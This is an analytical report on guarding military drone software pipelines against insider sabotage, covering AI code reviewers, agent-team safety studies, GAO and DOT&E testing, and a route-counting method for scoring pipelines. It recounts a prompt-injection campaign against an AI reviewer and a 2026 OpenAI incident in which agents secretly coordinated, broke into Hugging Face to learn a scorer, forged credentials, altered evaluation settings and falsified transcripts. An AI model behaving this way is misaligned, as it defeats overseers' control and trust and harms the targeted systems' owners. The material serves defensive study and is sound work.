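Most of the flaws in DARPA's contest and in Firefox were technical errors, such as misuse of memory. Code that sabotages a drone's flight behavior may contain no such errors, so a reviewer has to know what the drone should do to recognize the sabotage. An AI reviewer that has the written requirement, HOLD, would have a good chance of noticing LAND in the code. It would do less well if the insider had also changed the requirement, or if the harm depended on a military situation that nobody had described to it.

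Attackers also target AI reviewers. The security firm StepSecurity described an automated campaign against open-source projects in February 2026 that tried to replace the instructions of one project's AI reviewer. The reviewer, which used Claude, identified the attempt and refused to follow the new instructions. A program shouldn't depend on the reviewer catching every attempt, so it should keep the reviewer's instructions where a change's author can't edit them.

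There is therefore a strong case for having AI review every change, but a much weaker one for letting it replace a human approver, at least for code that controls when a drone flies or fires. An AI reviewer that can only block changes adds a chance of catching sabotage, as long as human reviewers don't read less carefully because they assume it has found everything.

### When agents work in teams

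*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents would check itself. The study gave the same tasks to a single agent and to teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All nine agents in a team used the same model. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose a balance. Teams gave safety less weight than single agents did:

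| Model | Shortfall of the team in the sepsis task, in percentage points of cases caught |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, it had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A program therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

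The researchers traced much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program. When they found harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The link was weaker in the news task.

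Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file.

This applies to a drone pipeline, where one agent might write the radio code and another the navigation code, with none testing what happens when the link fails in flight. But the remedy conflicts with the need for narrow permissions, because an agent that can change any file is a very powerful insider. The drone program could let its safety lead agent test everything and block a release, while requiring human approval for that agent's edits. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this arrangement. They also used only Claude models, and none of their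 agents was malicious.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI cooperated when they should have been working separately, during a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an internal service that stores software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work.

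OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents also got into the company's own systems. On July 13 they obtained the package service's signing key and forged administrator credentials. On July 19 they gained administrator access to a research cluster. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents also changed evaluation settings that day. No person had directed the agents to take any of these actions.

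Build machines commonly fetch libraries from the same kind of package service that coding agents use. A drone program should therefore give its agents a separate, read-only copy of the service, so that they can't leave messages for one another or alter what the build machines receive.

The events also show that one agent's judgment can easily give way to another's. In OpenAI's account, one agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. If two agents can talk to each other, a program shouldn't count them as independent approvers, even if they use different models.

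Reviewers also should not rely on an agent's own record of its work. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The drone program should use a separate system to record what its agents do.

These findings may not apply directly to a drone program. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the tests and asked the agents to break into software. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Ordinary coding agents would have less reason to look for a way around the rules. But they will sometimes get an impossible task too, such as satisfying a faulty test, so they need an acceptable way to give up and report the problem.

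METR's evidence is also limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and did not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. But The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies.

OpenAI has since tightened its controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, calls for isolating models during research and monitoring them closely when staff use them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models now train without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if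 the system itself fails, which is the right default for a drone pipeline as well.

If a release agent were sending a bad update to 500 drones an hour, a stop that took 35 seconds would limit the damage to about five more drones. But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitor triggers the stop. At OpenAI, an internal team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant that activity was. The agents rebuilt their message board on July 8, and the alert that led to the full discovery came 11 days later. The drone program would gain more from faster detection than from a faster stop. It could start by alerting a person outside the development team whenever an agent attempts something beyond its permissions, even if the attempt fails.

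## Testing a pipeline against one compromised insider

An insider needs only one way around the program's controls. An assessor who grades code review, signing and secure boot separately could rate all three highly even though one person can still change how the fleet behaves. A better measure is the smallest number of people who could make such a change together.

### Finding the smallest set

The method has four steps:

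1. The assessor writes down an outcome to prevent, for example that the drones land instead of holding position when they lose their radio link.
2. She lists every route by which someone could bring this about.
3. For each route, she writes down the smallest set of people or accounts that could complete it while everyone else followed the rules.
4. The size of the smallest set on the whole list is the pipeline's strength.

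Safety engineers do something similar when they look for a minimal cut set, the smallest combination of failures that could cause an accident.

The assessor does best to start at the drone and work backward. She lists every file, command and cable connection the drone accepts, then asks who can produce each one and who can change the rules that limit those people. If she followed a release forward from the source code, she might miss the settings files, because they don't go through the build.

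She must also count each person only once per route, however many of its steps that person can do. Two accounts count as one if the same person can reset both passwords, and an AI agent counts as whoever controls its instructions. She leaves out people who do their jobs honestly, such as key holders who sign a release they have no reason to doubt, because they are not part of the plot.

The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) puts threat modeling in the planning phase, which is a good time to draw up the first list. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a modeling tool, COLE, that can now build possible cyberattack paths automatically. The office has supported cyber analyses of the Navy's P-8A patrol plane and the Army's special-operations Black Hawks. A tool like COLE can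 find only routes through the parts that someone has entered in the model.

### The example fleet's score

Suppose three administrators can each edit the approval policy, and six operators can each send a settings file to the whole fleet. An outside organization already rebuilds every release, and resetting another person's account or signing card takes two administrators from different organizations.

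| Route to the fleet | Smallest set that could complete it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the approval policy, then release unreviewed code | One administrator | 1 |
| Send an unsigned settings file | One operator | 1 |
| Submit harmful source code | The author and the reviewer who approves it | 2 |
| Alter the program during the build | One administrator at the build machine and one at the outside rebuilder | 2 |
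| Take over other people's accounts or signing cards | Two administrators | 2 |
| Sign a file that nobody approved | Three of the five key holders | 3 |

The pipeline's strength is one, since either an administrator or the operator can defeat it alone. Requiring all five key holders to sign wouldn't change that, because neither route needs a dishonest key holder. The operator doesn't need a signature. The administrator can lower the required approvals to zero, after which the release passes the signing system's check and the key holders sign it in good faith. They might notice the missing approvals if their devices listed the approvers by name.

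The risk also depends on how many people could act alone. Suppose each has the same independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year as the key holders. With three administrators and six operators, the chance that at least one of the nine is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

### Raising the strength to two and then to three

The delays in this table are assumptions, and each row adds to the repairs above it.

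| Repair | Strength afterward | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| A second administrator approves every policy change | 1 | An hour per policy change |
| Drones accept settings only with signatures from two of three operations officers | 2 | 15 minutes per settings file, after one software release that adds the check |
| A second reviewer, from another team, approves every source change | 2 | Four hours per change |
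| A second outside organization rebuilds every release | 2 | None, unless the results differ |
| A third person approves policy changes and account resets | 2 | Another hour for each |
| Settings need three of five officers | 3 | Another 15 minutes per settings file |

Fixing the approval policy alone leaves the strength at one, because an operator can still send the settings file. A program that fixes only its most embarrassing gap may therefore gain very little.

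Together, the two repairs remove the 17% risk by making an attack require two compromised insiders, and neither slows down an ordinary code release. The most likely remaining failure is that two of the 12 developers become compromised in the same year. On the same assumptions, the chance of that is about 2.3%, and the two would still have to wait until the server assigned one to review the other's work.

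Getting to three takes four more repairs and slows releases. A four-hour wait for the second reviewer would leave the 2,000 drones exposed to a known flaw for another 333 drone-days. But a plot among the developers would then need three of the 12, which has a chance of about 0.15%. If officers are absent as often as the key holders, a rule that needs two of three officers blocks settings files 2.8% of the time. Requiring all three would block them 27% of the time, compared with 0.9% for three of five, so the program also needs more officers. The drone program should probably aim for three only on the arming software, which changes about once a year, and two everywhere else.

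The score is reliable only if people who follow the rules also notice what is wrong. A developer who deceives his reviewer can complete the source-code route alone. The assessor should therefore mark every route that one person could complete by deception. No rule can close those routes completely, so the program has to measure how often its people catch attempted deception.

### Exercises that test the score

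The table of routes describes what the pipeline should refuse, and exercises test whether it does. Someone outside the pipeline should authorize each exercise in writing and be able to stop it at any time. Very few other people should know about it beforehand.

| Exercise | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to release a harmless marked change | A rule or a person stops it before signing, and someone outside the team hears of it within an hour | The marked file gets a production signature |
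| Rebuild from source by outsiders | Their hash matches the software on a drone chosen at random | The hashes differ and nobody can explain why, or the outsiders can't complete the build |
| Timed key revocation | Every drone that has connected since the notice refuses a harmless file signed with the old key | Any of those drones accepts the file, or the program has no current release signed with another key |
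| Audit of emergency bypasses | Every bypass has a reason, two approvers, an alarm and a prompt review | Software or a rule changed without a matching record |

For the marked change, a tester could use a developer's account to add one line that writes a code word in the drone's log, and describe it as a spelling correction. The line does nothing in flight, but a reviewer who compares the code with the description should object. The tester should also try the other roles, using an administrator's account to attempt to edit the approval policy alone, and an operator's account to send one drone on a test range an unsigned copy of its existing settings. The test is only half passed if a reviewer rejects the marked change without reporting it, since a real insider could try again.

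One attempt is usually enough to test a rule that a server enforces, because the server should respond the same way each time. Reviewers are less predictable. If they catch ten marked changes out of ten, they could still be missing up to 26% of such changes (at 95% confidence). Catching 30 out of 30 would lower that limit to about 10%. The program should spread the attempts over a year or two, and expecting another may keep reviewers alert.

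The outsiders who do the rebuild should get the source and the list of tools but no help from the program's engineers. They should compare their build with software copied from a drone, since an insider might keep a clean copy on the server to show visitors.

The program can combine the revocation exercise with its required yearly change of working key. Timing starts when someone declares the old key stolen. The revocation notice spreads as slowly as a recall, so 85% of the fleet should refuse the old key within a day and 95% within a week. Drones in storage will still accept the old key, so the exercise should also check that ground stations withhold missions from them.

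The assessor should begin the bypass audit by comparing the approval records with the hashes of the software on the drones and with the history of the approval policy. A bypass that nobody recorded will be missing from the official list and will appear only as a mismatch in this comparison.

Some evidence suggests that preparation helps people report attacks. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E observed Navy ships reporting more incidents when red teams (authorized attackers) tested them during exercises. It credits an embedded cyber defense team and the response plans that team handed out before each assessment. Because the crews had recent guidance, a pipeline team that hasn't thought about sabotage for months might do worse.

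### What official testers have found in US weapons

In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported mission-critical weaknesses in nearly every weapon under development. At the time, the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion developing its weapons portfolio. According to the public radio station KETR, the tests took place from 2012 to 2017, and the testers used "relatively simple tools and techniques" to take control of systems, mostly undetected.

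Program officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. The Hill's *GAO audit reveals cyber vulnerabilities in US weapons systems* describes officials at one agency who had no test results to support their confidence and offered a list of security controls instead. Test teams had routinely defeated poorly implemented controls. The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) reports that GAO also thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon's testing was limited.

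Three years later, GAO (2021) reported that programs were doing more cyber testing. But contractors have to meet only the terms in their contracts, and some contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. The Pentagon added only vague ones afterward.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that fewer major programs had completed cybersecurity assessments before key events than a year earlier. Among programs on a rapid acquisition pathway, four of 19 had completed the recommended assessments, or planned to, before moving to another pathway, compared with three of 12 the year before. The B-52 bomber's new engines and new radar will each go through two key cybersecurity tests only after production starts, when flaws are harder to fix. GAO judged programs against guidance from 2020. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test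 and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since February, may change when programs test.

DOT&E tests finished or nearly finished systems. In fiscal 2025 it assessed whether 12 systems could survive enemy action, including cyberattacks, and rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the lower ratings. Over the previous nine years it rated 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable. The rise to 50% is encouraging but could easily be chance. If the true rate were still 30%, a group of 12 would include six or more survivable systems about 12% of the time.

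DOT&E considered testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations that year. The limitations it lists include networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to touch. It also recommends cyber assessments of software factories and their supply chains, which suggests that not every evaluation has included them.

Separately from these evaluations, DOT&E supported more than 70 cyber assessment events in fiscal 2025. Two kinds come closest to an insider test:

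- Nine missions tested physical access to military facilities. The teams found weaknesses at several sites that let them go on to attack computer systems.
- Six long-running campaigns gave red teams more time on military networks. DOT&E has explained that stealthy reconnaissance over a long period can reveal weaknesses that an exercise of one or two weeks might miss.

DOT&E also reports that red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Better defenses may be part of the reason, but the office also says the teams need more resources. In fiscal 2022 DOT&E had already warned that shortages of people and money limited its ability to imitate a hostile state.

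The test office has since lost staff of its own. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that cuts after May 2025 had reduced its capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Some of the remaining staff now handle programs outside their expertise, and they told GAO that weapons with undocumented problems are more likely to reach units.

Testers will also depend more on the pipelines, because the Department of War instruction on mission software requires them to accept validated scans and automated test results as evidence if these are realistic enough. That avoids repeated work, but an insider who controls a pipeline may be able to falsify its results. The instruction also has the test office use data from adversarial testing when judging the risk to missions, which is a sensible safeguard. No results of evaluations under the instruction appear to be public yet.

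### What remains classified

The public versions of these reports leave out most of the detail an outsider would need. DOT&E's annual report refers readers to classified reports for the cyber results of the Navy's new jamming pod and its MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone. Network owners receive the classified results of the assessments in their commands. Even GAO's 2018 report used a fictitious weapon to illustrate how much software real weapons contain.

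Classification is reasonable because a published list of weaknesses would help an enemy, but it means outsiders can't tell which weapons failed, whether programs fixed the flaws, or whether a test began with an insider's access. There appears to be no public figure for how often testers with one employee's account have put unauthorized software on a US weapon. Lack of data is another obstacle. DOT&E had too little to judge the resilience to cyberattack of the main system that US Cyber Command is assembling for its operations.

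The Pentagon could publish more without naming any weapon, such as how many release pipelines it had assessed in a year and how many had a strength of one, two or three. Congress and allied buyers could then see whether the numbers were improving, while an enemy would learn little about where to attack.
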